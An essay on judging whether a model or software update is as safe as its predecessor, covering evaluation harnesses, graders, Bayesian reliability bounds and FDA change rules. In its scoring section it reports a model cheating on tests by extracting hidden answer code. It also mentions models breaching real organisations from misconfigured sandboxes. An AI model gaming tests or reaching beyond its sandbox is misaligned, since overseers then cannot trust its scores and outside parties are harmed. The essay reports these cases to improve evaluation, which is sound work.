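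OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives some idea of how Sol would have done with better memory. Preserving its reasoning and condensing long conversations raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but it also has a good reason to prefer these settings, since its own products use them. A safety case should rely on tests with the harness that people will use. If the test measures a dangerous ability, a harness that discards the model's earlier work will understate the risk.

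Most harness changes have smaller effects. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared many models and harnesses across benchmarks. The best and worst models differed by 0.451 score units, while the best and worst harnesses differed by 0.087.

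These averages are only partly reassuring, because successive versions of a model usually differ much less than the best and worst models on the market. A harness gap of 0.087 on a scale from 0 to 1 is nearly 9 percentage points, which could easily exceed the effect of an update. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro with a standardised harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own, Claude Code.

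A harness can also suit one model better than another. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested GPT-4o and two Claude models on customer-service tasks. GPT-4o tied with the stronger Claude model on one harness and came last on another, although each model ran only 15 tasks per harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which tests models on medical tasks, therefore reports the interaction between model and harness separately from the average effect of each and from the variation between repeated runs.

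### Time, memory and the sandbox

Limits on time, memory or text can also change a score. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI forces the model to answer once it has used 660,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) and ends the attempt after 1,000,000. An update that makes a model reason for longer could lower its score under these limits, even if the updated model would solve more problems without them.

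Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured how computing resources affect scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Engineers tried six resource settings while keeping the model, harness and tasks the same. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no resource limit than under the strictest setting, which stopped an attempt as soon as it used more than the recommended memory.

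Up to three times the recommended amount, extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of attempts, but the success rate changed no more than chance would explain, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, the success rate rose by almost 4 points because the model could use memory-intensive methods, such as installing large software packages. An evaluation with a generous resource limit therefore tests a slightly different ability from one with a strict limit.

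The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises caution about differences under 3 points on such tests unless the settings match. It also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, but did not measure this. Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set new limits for version 4.0, and report fewer errors and timeouts than in version 3.0.

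Parts of the tooling can also conflict with one another. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two harnesses gave models a different version of Node (a program that runs JavaScript) than the grader used. In 13 attempts, the model rebuilt a component with the harness's version, and the grader then crashed.

Faulty tooling can cause harm directly, because the sandbox is also supposed to stop a model from affecting anything outside the test. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A developer who changes a sandbox should therefore check both whether the scores stay the same and what a model could reach from inside it.

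### Changing the grader

Many developers use a language model to grade another model's answers, and replace the grader when a newer version comes out. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared graders' verdicts with reference labels on four sets of answers. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up raised accuracy on one set from 46.3% to 61.7%. No move between successive releases of another model, MiniMax, made a significant difference.

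Even the better graders had biases. The latest MiniMax model changed 14.7% of its verdicts when Yang and colleagues swapped the order of two answers. Asking the same grader several times didn't help much, because it tended to repeat its mistakes. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2% with five votes instead of one.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common assumption that newer graders are stricter. They had old and new versions of three models score the same research proposals, and they distinguish three ways in which a new grader can differ:

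| What changes | Effect on the scores | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Scores rise or fall together, and the order stays the same | Convert the old scores to the new scale |
| Order | Some proposals swap places | Grade the old material again |
| Resolution | Most proposals get the same score | Don't use the new grader |

The new Qwen grader was more lenient than the old one by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma grader seemed stricter on a specially constructed set of proposals, but on a broader set the difference could have been chance. The new Mistral grader gave 93% of proposals the same score and barely distinguished good proposals from bad ones, although it still wrote specific comments on each. A developer who looked only at its average score would have mistaken this failure for leniency. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of its scores, and the grader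 worked normally on computer code.

Converting old scores to a new scale can correct an average, but it is unreliable for counting negative flips. Zhang and Yang found that a single conversion formula removed less than 8% of the disagreement over individual proposals. For a regression test, the developer should therefore regrade version A's saved answers with the new grader, even if it seems to differ from the old one only in strictness.

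Zhang and Yang propose checking a new grader with about 200 trial gradings before using it. They set the check's thresholds after seeing some of their data. The check then gave the expected diagnosis for two later pairs of graders, which is promising, but two pairs are too few to show how often it would miss a problem.

A grader can also change while its model stays the same. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates an unannounced change by adding instructions to penalise every error and choose the lower score when in doubt. The software that reads a grader's verdict can affect results too. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, the program recorded "A" whenever it could not read the first verdict. It did not count these cases, so the researchers could not tell how much of a large rise in accuracy was real.

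### Scoring rules and statistics

The last step turns individual results into a single figure. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in this calculation. As METR (2026) explains in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, the old method included a penalty on β that made every curve too flat. For the most capable models, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so their time horizons were too high. The correction cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' less. The old method had therefore exaggerated the improvement from one generation to the next, even though it treated every model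 the same way.

The corrected method can still give strange results. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours but failed some tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When METR changed those failures to successes in the data, the time horizon fell to 9 hours because the curve became steeper. An update that fixed only these easy failures would make the model more reliable but look less capable. Leaving out the public tasks cut the same model's time horizon by 40%, to just over 7 hours.

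Someone also has to decide which results count. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often exploited faults in the test environment or broke the rules of a task, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more of this cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

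| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

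Using the same rule for both versions would not solve the problem. If version A rarely cheats and version B cheats often, the rule barely affects A's score but could determine B's result. The developer should choose a rule before the test, show how the result would change under the other rules, and report the increase in cheating as a separate finding.

### How older industries check their tools

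Makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices also rely on software to build and test their products. Before they trust such a tool, they may have to qualify it, which means producing evidence that it is reliable enough for a particular use.

Part 8 of ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, bases the amount of evidence a tool needs on two judgements. The first is whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error into the car or let one go unnoticed, and the second is how likely other checks are to catch the mistake. If a fault could do neither, or if other checks would almost certainly catch the mistake, the tool needs no qualification. Otherwise, the developer can test the tool, assess how its maker developed it, show that the maker followed a safety standard, or rely on experience of using it. For the most safety-critical parts of a car, the standard generally favours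 tests or development to a safety standard over experience. Evidence from experience applies only to the version of the tool that people used.

In aviation, DO-178C defines which software tools need qualification, and its companion document DO-330 explains how to qualify them. A tool needs qualification if it replaces or reduces a required check and nobody verifies its output. The strictest rules apply to tools whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software. Tools that can miss an error but can't introduce one have fewer requirements, though for the most critical software the requirements increase if the developer also uses the tool's results to justify skipping other work. A change-impact argument uses evaluation tools in a similar way, because the developer relies on a good result to justify not repeating the rest of the assessment. DO-330 also requires an impact analysis when a qualified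 tool or its operating environment changes.

The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on computer software assurance, finalised in 2025, is less prescriptive. It covers software that companies use to manufacture devices or run their quality systems, not the software inside a device. A manufacturer identifies what the software is for, asks whether a failure could foreseeably compromise safety, and matches the testing to that risk. Low-risk software may need only informal tests, while high-risk software needs more rigorous ones, with a record of the results. By this reasoning, the stroke program's scoring script deserves rigorous testing, because an error in it could hide missed strokes.

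### What AI evaluation would need

An equivalent for AI evaluation would start with a written description of what the tool has to do. For the scoring script, this would include how to count doubtful cases, since two engineers could count them differently in good faith. The developer would then fix the version of every part of the tooling and test it on material with known answers. For example, the developer could run the script on a list of flags that contains 50 deliberate errors and check that it finds exactly those 50.

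A language model that grades answers needs a larger test because it makes occasional mistakes. If specialists collect 300 harmful answers and the grader catches them all, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of answers like these. The test should also include harmless answers, or a grader that calls everything harmful would pass.

The developer could also keep one unchanged model as a control and run it through all the evaluation tools before every comparison. If its score changes more than usual, something in the tools has probably changed, perhaps without anyone recording it. A stable score is weaker evidence that the tools haven't changed, because a change may affect version B and not the control.

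AI evaluation tools are harder to qualify than most engineering tools because their error rates can depend on the model they test. Suppose a chatbot's old version gives harmful answers 5% of the time and its new version 6%. If the grader catches 80% of the old version's harmful answers but only 60% of the new version's, which are worded more politely, the measured rates will be 4.0% and 3.6%. The update will seem to make harmful answers less common when it makes them more common. Using the same grader for both versions doesn't prevent this error, and neither does a larger sample.

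To find it, specialists have to check a random sample of answers from both versions, including answers that the grader called harmless. They must repeat this after each update, because a grader that worked well on version A's answers may not work as well on version B's. In DO-330's terms, every new model changes the tool's operating environment, even if the tool itself stays the same.

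## What the old version's safety record says about the new one

Even a small doubt about whether version B is as good as version A can outweigh A's years of safe use. This weakens the argument that B is safe because A ran safely for years and B is at least as good. The argument is appealing because a developer may be able to test B on only a few thousand scans, while A has processed far more in real use.

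Engineers express such a record as a probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that a system fails on a randomly chosen case from real use. For the stroke program, a failure means not flagging a large brain bleed that any specialist would recognise, which is much rarer than an ordinary missed stroke.

### Why the two records can't be added together

Suppose version A has read 99,000 scans and version B has read 1,000, all without such a failure. If the developer adds them together, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that the pfd is below 0.00003. But the rule assumes that every scan had the same chance of failure, and the update may have changed that chance. Version B's 1,000 scans alone support a limit of 0.003, a hundred times higher. Even if B failed on one scan in 1,000 on average, it would have a 37% chance of reading 1,000 scans without a failure.

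IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past use as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, suggest that this is too strict. Small changes can make a system much less reliable, but they rarely do, so the old record is still relevant. It is hard to work out how much it should count.

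Some nuclear engineers treat the old and new systems as two products of the same development process, so a good record for the old one raises confidence in the process, and therefore in the new one. According to *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020), this approach has two main drawbacks. The assessor has to describe in detail how reliable the process's products tend to be, and show that the systems and their uses are similar enough, which is often hard for software.

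### Using only the beliefs that someone can defend

Bayesian inference starts with a prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible value of the probability of failure on demand (pfd) before testing. Each test result then shifts these probabilities. An assessor might have good reasons to be 80% confident that the pfd is below 0.001, but rarely has grounds for choosing the distribution's exact shape. Choosing a shape for convenience can make the result more optimistic than the evidence supports.

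Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by requiring only beliefs that the assessor can defend. Of the many prior distributions consistent with those beliefs, it uses the one that leads to the worst conclusion. Anyone who accepts the beliefs can be sure that the result isn't too optimistic, provided the model of how failures occur is right.

Littlewood and colleagues apply the method to the claim that a new system is "not worse than the existing system". Regulators of medical devices and railways use similar comparisons. Suppose the assessor knows A's pfd exactly and calls it p_A. The only belief about B is a confidence c that its pfd is no higher than A's. There are two cases:

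- With probability c, B is no worse than A, so its pfd is at most p_A.
- With probability 1 − c, B is worse than A. Nothing in the stated beliefs limits how much worse, so its pfd could be as high as 1.

B's expected pfd, the average over both cases, is therefore at most

c × p_A + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p_A)c

If p_A is 0.0001 and c is 0.99, the bound is about 0.0101, a hundred times A's pfd. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Improving version A's record would hardly help, because the bound would be 0.01 even if A never failed. To reduce the bound to twice A's pfd, the assessor would need 99.99% confidence that B is no worse.

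In practice, nobody knows A's pfd exactly either. If the assessor has 1% doubt that it is below 0.0001, the bound roughly doubles, to 0.0201.

A stroke program that misses every large bleed is an absurd worst case, and a short test would rule it out. Littlewood and colleagues also derive a bound for use after B has passed some tests. With p_A fixed at 0.0001, it gives these limits on B's expected pfd:

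| Failure-free cases with B | c = 0.99 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0101 | 0.50005 |
| 100 | 0.00014 | 0.0029 |
| 1,000 | 0.000104 | 0.00038 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001004 | 0.00013 |

After some testing, the worst case is a version that is bad enough to matter but good enough to have passed so far. The bound falls quickly at first because very bad versions would soon have failed. But it can never fall below A's pfd of 0.0001, however many tests B passes, because "no worse" allows B to be exactly as good as A, and the assessor has stated no belief that B might be better.

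The assessor can remove this floor by defending a stronger belief, such as a 50% chance that the old system has no dangerous faults. That belief may be reasonable for a simple shutdown device in a nuclear plant, but it is hard to defend for a trained model that reads brain scans.

Littlewood and colleagues know of no real case in which anyone has quantified c. For repairs to ordinary software, they suggest 0.5 as a cautious value, since repairs are more likely to help than to harm. With that value, the bound in the table is still nearly four times A's pfd after 1,000 clean cases.

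### Why A's distribution is too optimistic for B

Littlewood and colleagues show that it is optimistic to use everything known about A's pfd as the prior for B and then update it with B's test results, even when the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A.

For example, suppose there is a 90% chance that A's pfd is 0.0001 and a 10% chance that it is 0.1. If B had the same prior, 1,000 clean tests would practically rule out the higher value, and B's expected pfd would be 0.0001. Now suppose instead that B lowers the pfd in the bad case from 0.1 to 0.001, so it is never worse than A. A version with a pfd of 0.001 has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests. After the same clean tests, there is therefore still a 4% chance that B's pfd is 0.001, and its expected pfd is about 0.00014.

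The improvement has made the remaining fault harder to find. An assessor who knows that B is no worse than A still doesn't know how quickly tests would expose a bad B.

Using the old version A's distribution as the prior for the new version B introduces an error that can grow with the amount of testing. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the worst-case expected probability of failure on demand after 100,000 failure-free cases is 0.000026. Using A's distribution would give 0.000009, about a third of that.

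### When a longer record for A lowers confidence in B

Safety requirements often set a limit on the pfd and ask how confident the developer is that the system meets it. Suppose the stroke program's pfd must be at most 0.0001, and the developer considers three possibilities:

| Possibility | A's pfd | B's pfd | Initial probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are good | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 85% |
| Both are inadequate | Just over 0.0001 | Just over 0.0001 | 10% |
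| Only B is inadequate | 0 | Just over 0.0001 | 5% |

The developer is 95% confident that B is no worse than A, and 85% confident that B meets the limit. If A now builds up a failure-free record, confidence that B meets the limit changes as follows:

| Failure-free scans with A | Confidence in B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% |
| 10,000 | 89.9% |
| 30,000 | 92.0% |
| 100,000 | 86.2% |
| 300,000 | 45.8% |

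At first, the record makes it less likely that both versions are inadequate. But a very long record also makes it less likely that A has a pfd of 0.00001, because a version with that pfd would probably have failed by then. This leaves the possibility that A never fails, and in this example B is inadequate exactly when A never fails.

Salako and colleagues found the same pattern in an example of a self-driving vehicle that moves to a new city. As the vehicle's record in the old city grew longer, the number of accident-free miles needed in the new one first fell, in some cases to zero, and then rose without limit.

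Being 95% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one doesn't rule out that an excellent old version makes a bad new one more likely, because it doesn't specify where the other 5% of the probability lies. Few developers would believe in such a link. Salako and colleagues argue that when the worst case looks absurd, assessors should look for evidence they left out or a mistake in translating the evidence into mathematics. Sometimes the absurd case is also a limit of plausible ones, and then assessors can't dismiss it. Salako and colleagues call it unethical and dangerous to simply choose the assumptions that give the best result.

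### Improvements that hold however good A was

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, solve this problem for what they call "unconditional improvement". The assessor must have the same confidence c that B is no worse, whatever A's true pfd is. In symbols, if X_A and X_B are the two unknown pfds, then

P(X_B ≤ X_A, given that X_A lies in I) = c

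for every range of values I. In the three-way example, this condition fails because the confidence drops to zero when A's pfd is 0.

Whether a developer can claim this depends on why they expect B to be better. The table adapts some of the cases Salako and colleagues discuss.

| Reason to expect B to be no worse | Main source of doubt | Does it hold whatever A's pfd? |
|---|---|---|
| A team built B as a replacement, using better methods | B may be an unusually poor product, or A an unusually good one | No |
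| Engineers repaired known faults in A | The repair may have introduced a new fault | Yes |
| Engineers added an independent safety device to A | The device may interfere with A | Yes |
| The new conditions of use seem easier for products of this kind | This product may find them harder | No |

An added safety device gives the clearest case. Suppose version B consisted of version A plus a separate bleed detector that could add flags but never remove them. Every bleed that B missed would then be one that A also missed, so B's pfd couldn't be higher unless the detector interfered with A. (Extra flags could still delay other patients, which would need a separate argument.)

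The retrained version B doesn't fit this pattern, because retraining nearly always causes some negative flips. Even if most retrained models are better than the ones they replace, this one may be an exception. A large test with few negative flips would help, but it wouldn't show that B's dangerous failures are a subset of A's.

If the condition does hold, Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues give a formula for confidence that B meets its required pfd:

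confidence = c(1 − ε)ⁿ / [c(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Here p is the required pfd, ε is a lower pfd that the developer hopes both versions have reached, and n is the number of failure-free cases with B. The formula compares two possibilities, that B's pfd is ε (probability c) and that it is just high enough to miss the requirement (probability 1 − c). Each failure-free case is slightly more likely if B's pfd is ε, so it slightly raises the odds that it is.

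With c = 0.95, p = 0.0001 and ε = 0.00001, the odds that B meets the requirement at release (n = 0) are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. After 10,000 clean cases, they rise by a factor of about 2.46, to 47 to 1. The table compares these odds with those for a developer who has no record for A and starts with 70% confidence that B's pfd is at most 0.00001.

| Failure-free cases with B | With A's record and an unconditional improvement | Without A's record |
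|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 70.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.9% | 85.2% |
| 30,000 | 99.6% | 97.2% |

The old version's record is most useful when B is released and matters less as B builds up its own. At 50 scans a day, one hospital would need 200 days to reach 10,000 scans and about 20 months to reach 30,000.

The figures in the middle column are also a best case, because the formula gives the limit as A's failure-free record grows without end. The worst-case confidence is lower for any finite record, and Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues had not yet worked out the complete solution for that case. The developer also needs some prior evidence that each version has a pfd of at most ε.

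At release, the formula reduces to c, so A's record, however long, can't raise confidence in B above c. If a regulator required 95% confidence and accepted that c was 0.95, the developer could in theory skip operational testing of B. But the developer needs independent grounds for c, such as how often similar changes have made past systems worse.

### Earning a new record in stages

A developer can use version B on a small scale first and expand its use as B's own safety record grows. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how fast use can expand. Their "confidence horizon" is how much longer a system can run before the chance of a failure exceeds an agreed limit.

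Their simplest model starts with a prior confidence that the system has no dangerous faults. If it does have some, the worst case is again an intermediate pfd, because a system with a high pfd would already have failed and one with a tiny pfd would probably survive the next period too. The table shows the prior confidence needed for a 95% chance of no failure in the next period of use.

| Length of the next period, compared with the failure-free record so far | Prior confidence needed |
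|---|---|
| One fifth as long | 50% |
| Equally long | 82% |
| Five times as long | 92% |
| A hundred times as long | 95% |

A short safety record can therefore justify a modest further period of operation even when prior confidence is low, but it adds almost nothing to confidence in a period a hundred times as long as the record.

These periods measure the amount of use, not calendar time. If the number of vehicles or hospitals stays constant, one clean year with 92% prior confidence supports another five years. If the number grows linearly from zero, total use grows with the square of time. Five times the first year's use then accumulates in only √6 − 1 ≈ 1.45 years, so one clean year supports less than another year and a half.

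Bishop and colleagues give the example of a company that runs five self-driving vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month. Its confidence horizon drops to about ten months when production starts. If the company adds only three a month in the first year, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months.

Few people would believe that a trained model has no dangerous faults, but over short periods a very low pfd has nearly the same effect as having none. Suppose the developer of the stroke program is 92% confident that version B's pfd is at most 0.00001. A record of 100 clean scans would support about 500 more, over which a pfd that low would add at most half a percentage point to the risk. A record of 10,000 would support 50,000 more, but a version with a pfd of 0.00001 has a 39% chance of failing at least once in that many scans, so its pfd can no longer be treated as zero.

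Staged release of this kind suits the first days or weeks of use, or a simple system that might never fail. At 100 hospitals with 50 scans a day each, a version with a pfd of 0.00001 would miss a large bleed every 20 days on average. By then, the developer has to estimate the failure rate instead of predicting no failures.

The calculation also assumes that the system and its use stay the same. A developer who updates the model every month has to start a new record each month or show that the old one still applies. Bishop and colleagues suggested combining their method with the results on improved systems but had not yet worked out how.

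### Monitoring and stopping rules

Staged release protects patients only if the developer notices failures and acts on them. Daily flag counts are available immediately, but missed bleeds are discovered only when the final diagnoses arrive. If those take a week, one hospital will have used version B on 350 more scans by then, and 100 hospitals will have used it on 35,000. Each stage should therefore last long enough for the diagnoses to arrive.

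The developer should also decide in advance what would stop the release. Suppose the rule for a pilot of 5,000 scans is to withdraw version B after the first missed large bleed. The chance that this happens depends on the true pfd:

| Version B's pfd | Chance of withdrawal during the pilot |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 5% |
| 0.0001 | 39% |
| 0.001 | 99% |

The rule will almost certainly withdraw a very bad version and will rarely withdraw a very good one. If version B only just meets the requirement of 0.0001, whether it is withdrawn depends largely on chance. A looser rule would withdraw fewer acceptable versions but expose more patients to bad ones.

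In the model by Bishop and colleagues, a single failure removes all confidence that the system will run without failures. They consider this reasonable early on. If a vehicle is supposed to have less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 is a strong warning. Later, even an acceptable system will have some accidents, and their method can't yet distinguish these from accidents that show the system is unsafe.

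After a failure, the developer usually tries to repair the fault. Salako and colleagues warn that restarting the assessment after a repair can give too optimistic a result if it ignores what the failure revealed. If the developer was 95% confident before the failure, the reasons for that confidence may have been wrong. Bishop and colleagues say that repeated repairs to a machine-learning system may move the failure rate up and down without clearly improving it.

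### When going back is unsafe

Developers usually respond to a failed release by rolling back to the previous version, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic GPT-4o update. For the hospital, that would mean reinstalling version A, which has a much longer record than B.

However, a rollback is also a change, and version A's record applies only if the hospital still uses it in the same way. Several things could have changed since version B arrived:

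- The hospital may have bought a scanner whose images version A has never read.
- Version B may have saved records in a format that version A can't open.
- Version B may have repaired a serious fault, such as a security hole, which the rollback would bring back.
- Radiologists may have learned to rely on version B for a kind of stroke that version A often misses.

Littlewood and colleagues point out that their mathematics also covers old software in new conditions, where the claim is that the new conditions are no harder than the old ones. Engineers wrongly assumed this when they reused guidance equipment from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5, where conditions turned out to be different. A hospital that returns to version A after changing its scanners would rely on the same kind of claim.

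To keep a rollback available, the developer can run version A in the background during the pilot, without showing its flags to staff. This would show whether version A can still read the hospital's images and how its results compare with version B's. The developer should also rehearse the switch, because scans that arrive during it could be lost. If version A is no longer safe either, the hospital needs another fallback, such as having radiologists read every scan in order of arrival.

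### Too cautious or not cautious enough?

Littlewood and colleagues accept that conservative Bayesian inference can give results too pessimistic to use, and that an assessor may then have to turn to a more optimistic method. They suggest using the conservative method as a check. If an optimistic calculation puts B's expected pfd at 0.0002 before any testing, the assessor can work out the value of c at which the conservative bound would match it. With A's pfd at 0.0001, c would have to be 99.99%. If nobody can defend that much confidence, the optimistic result depends on an assumption that needs its own evidence.

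Popov (2025) makes the opposite criticism in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, arguing that methods with a single failure rate, including conservative Bayesian inference, can be too optimistic because they treat all miles alike. A vehicle may be much more likely to crash in snow than on a clear motorway, so its overall crash rate depends on how often it meets each condition.

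Popov's main example has five driving conditions, the most dangerous of which initially accounts for an expected 10% of driving. Five vehicles then drive a total of 500 miles without an accident, including 127 miles in that condition. This lowers the estimated accident rate in the dangerous condition from 0.0066 to 0.0047 per mile, but raises the condition's expected share of future driving to about 23%. Popov's figures imply that the expected overall accident rate rises by about 7%. A model with a single accident rate for all conditions would have given a lower estimate after the same 500 miles.

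Bishop and colleagues had already limited their method to cases where past and future use are alike. For example, they warned against using a summer record to predict safety in winter. Popov considers this similarity hard to justify and even harder to enforce, so making it a condition does not settle the disagreement.

Popov's own method depends on a similar assumption, that the vehicles' recent miles are evidence of where they will drive in future. If engineers deliberately chose difficult roads for a test, the result would wrongly suggest that ordinary driving had become more difficult. His examples are also invented, so they show that the error is possible but not how large it is in practice.

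For the stroke program, the developer can record results separately for each scanner and kind of patient, and measure how common each is in normal use. Suppose version A had a pfd of 0.00005 on ordinary scans and 0.001 on scans blurred by movement. If blurred scans rose from 2% to 10% of the total, the overall pfd would roughly double, from 0.00007 to about 0.00015, with no change to the software. The clean record from the earlier period would then no longer be a reliable guide to the current pfd, even for version A.

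## Regulators' rules on which updates need a new assessment

A developer who has traced, tested and scored an update must still find out whether the law allows its release without a new assessment. Regulators settle this in three main ways. Some let the developer decide and record the reasons. Some approve a class of changes in advance. Others define in law how large a change must be before it requires a new assessment.

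These designs differ in when an outsider first sees the change-impact argument. If the maker decides, an inspector may not read the record until years after the release, if ever. If the regulator approves changes in advance, it judges a plan for updates before the new version exists. Even when the law sets a threshold, the maker usually has to judge whether the update crosses it.

### The questions for a US medical device

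Most moderate-risk medical devices reach the US market through a premarket notification called a 510(k). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a device if its maker shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, which means roughly that it is as safe and effective. The maker needs a new 510(k) for a major change in the device's intended use, or for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device".

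FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how to apply this rule. It is guidance and not binding, but a maker who takes another approach still has to satisfy the regulation. The maker first considers the purpose of the change. If the purpose is to improve patients' outcomes significantly or to reduce a known risk, the change probably needs a new 510(k), because significant improvements count as well as losses. Otherwise, the maker works through four questions:

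1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, record it.
2. Does it only return the device to the specification that FDA last cleared? If so, record it.
3. Could it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control, or does it require a new or altered safeguard against serious harm? If so, submit a new 510(k).
4. Could it significantly affect the clinical functions or performance on which the intended use depends? If so, submit a new 510(k).

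Serious harm means death, permanent impairment or an injury that needs professional treatment. A maker who reaches the end without having to submit anything also checks a list of common kinds of change. For example, a complete rewrite of a core algorithm may need a new 510(k) even if the maker claims the same performance.

Several of FDA's hypothetical examples come in pairs, in which similar changes lead to different answers.

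| Device | Change that passes the question | Change that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory analyser that mixes up its chemical records | Engineers correct a coding mistake (question 2) | Engineers correct a wrongly worded requirement and add a database, so they go on to question 3 |
| Surgical robot that stops too often | The software calculates movement better and keeps the same safety limit (question 3) | The software allows more movement before it stops, which needs a new 510(k) |
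| Laboratory analyser that is too slow | Samples reach the test sooner, so the machine handles 5% more of them in the same time (question 4) | Samples react with the chemicals for less time, which needs a new 510(k) |

In these examples, what the changed code does matters more than how much code changes. The FDA also mentions a new company logo, which might require changes to many parts of a program without affecting any patient.

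Suppose FDA has cleared version A of the stroke program. The developer answers no to the first two questions, because retraining isn't a security repair and version A already met its specification. The answer to the third question is debatable. A missed stroke can cause permanent disability, but the developer could say that radiologists still read every scan. A reviewer could reply that the harm comes from the delay, which that safeguard doesn't prevent.

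Under the fourth question, version B needs a new 510(k), because the program's intended use depends on the share of strokes it finds. FDA requires one for the same reason in its example of a change to an algorithm that raises an alarm for life-threatening heart rhythms in intensive care. That change affects sensitivity (the share of real cases the algorithm finds) and specificity (the share of other cases it correctly leaves alone).

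FDA expects the maker to decide whether to submit a change before testing it. An unexpected test result reopens a decision not to submit. If the change could significantly affect safety, the maker has to submit even when every test goes well, so the 5,000-scan comparison would support the application but not replace it.

FDA also tells makers to compare each new version with the device it last cleared, not with the previous version. This prevents small losses from adding up over several updates without a new assessment. Makers have to assess simultaneous changes separately and together, which might have helped with an update like OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o, where each change had looked beneficial alone. If nobody can estimate how likely a software failure is to cause harm, the maker has to judge the risk only by how severe the harm would be. In that case, the developer of the stroke program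 could not dismiss a missed large bleed as too rare to matter.

The scoring script isn't part of the device, so the questions don't apply to it directly. But FDA warns that extensive changes to test scripts can be a sign of extensive changes to the software being tested, and advises manufacturers to find out why the scripts changed.

### The letter to file

A maker that concludes a change needs no new 510(k) writes down its reasons and keeps the record, which the industry calls a letter to file. If the developer fixed a fault in the stroke program's scan-fetching routine, it would use the letter to describe the fix, answer the four questions and cite the risk assessment and test results.

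Manufacturers do not send the letter to FDA, but the agency's investigators can ask for it during an inspection. Hospitals and patients do not normally see it. According to a note FDA added to its older guidance on software validation, the rules on such records changed on 2 February 2026, when the agency adopted the international standard ISO 13485. FDA considers the old and new requirements substantially similar, and it still listed the 2017 guidance as final in June 2026.

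This arrangement lets a maker release a repair immediately and gives FDA more time for riskier changes. However, the company decides whether it needs to submit an application, and it saves money and time if it decides it doesn't. The engineers who write "no impact" may believe it, but the studies of impact analysis found that experienced developers often don't know what they have missed.

### A judgement that FDA rejected

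iRhythm Technologies sells the Zio AT, a patch that records a patient's heartbeat for up to 14 days and transmits irregular rhythms to a monitoring centre. FDA had cleared it for patients who were not in critical care. In September 2019, the company adjusted an algorithm to improve its performance. According to its own summary of the change, nothing in the algorithm had changed "that would significantly affect any clinical outcome".

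FDA inspected the company in July and August 2022. In its warning letter of 25 May, *iRhythm Technologies, Inc. MARCS-CMS 643474* (2023), FDA concluded that the change had needed a new 510(k). It reasoned that the algorithm affects how accurately the system detects irregular rhythms, and that a missed or incorrect detection could leave a patient untreated. The company would have needed patient data to show that the device still performed as well as before. FDA relied on its general guidance on device changes, under which a performance change that needs such data also needs a new 510(k). That guidance applies the same legal threshold as the software guidance.

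iRhythm's summary said that the change *would* not significantly affect patients, while the regulation asks whether it *could*. A company can sincerely predict a good outcome and still have to let FDA check the prediction. In this case, FDA found that the company's replies had not explained why the changes could not significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

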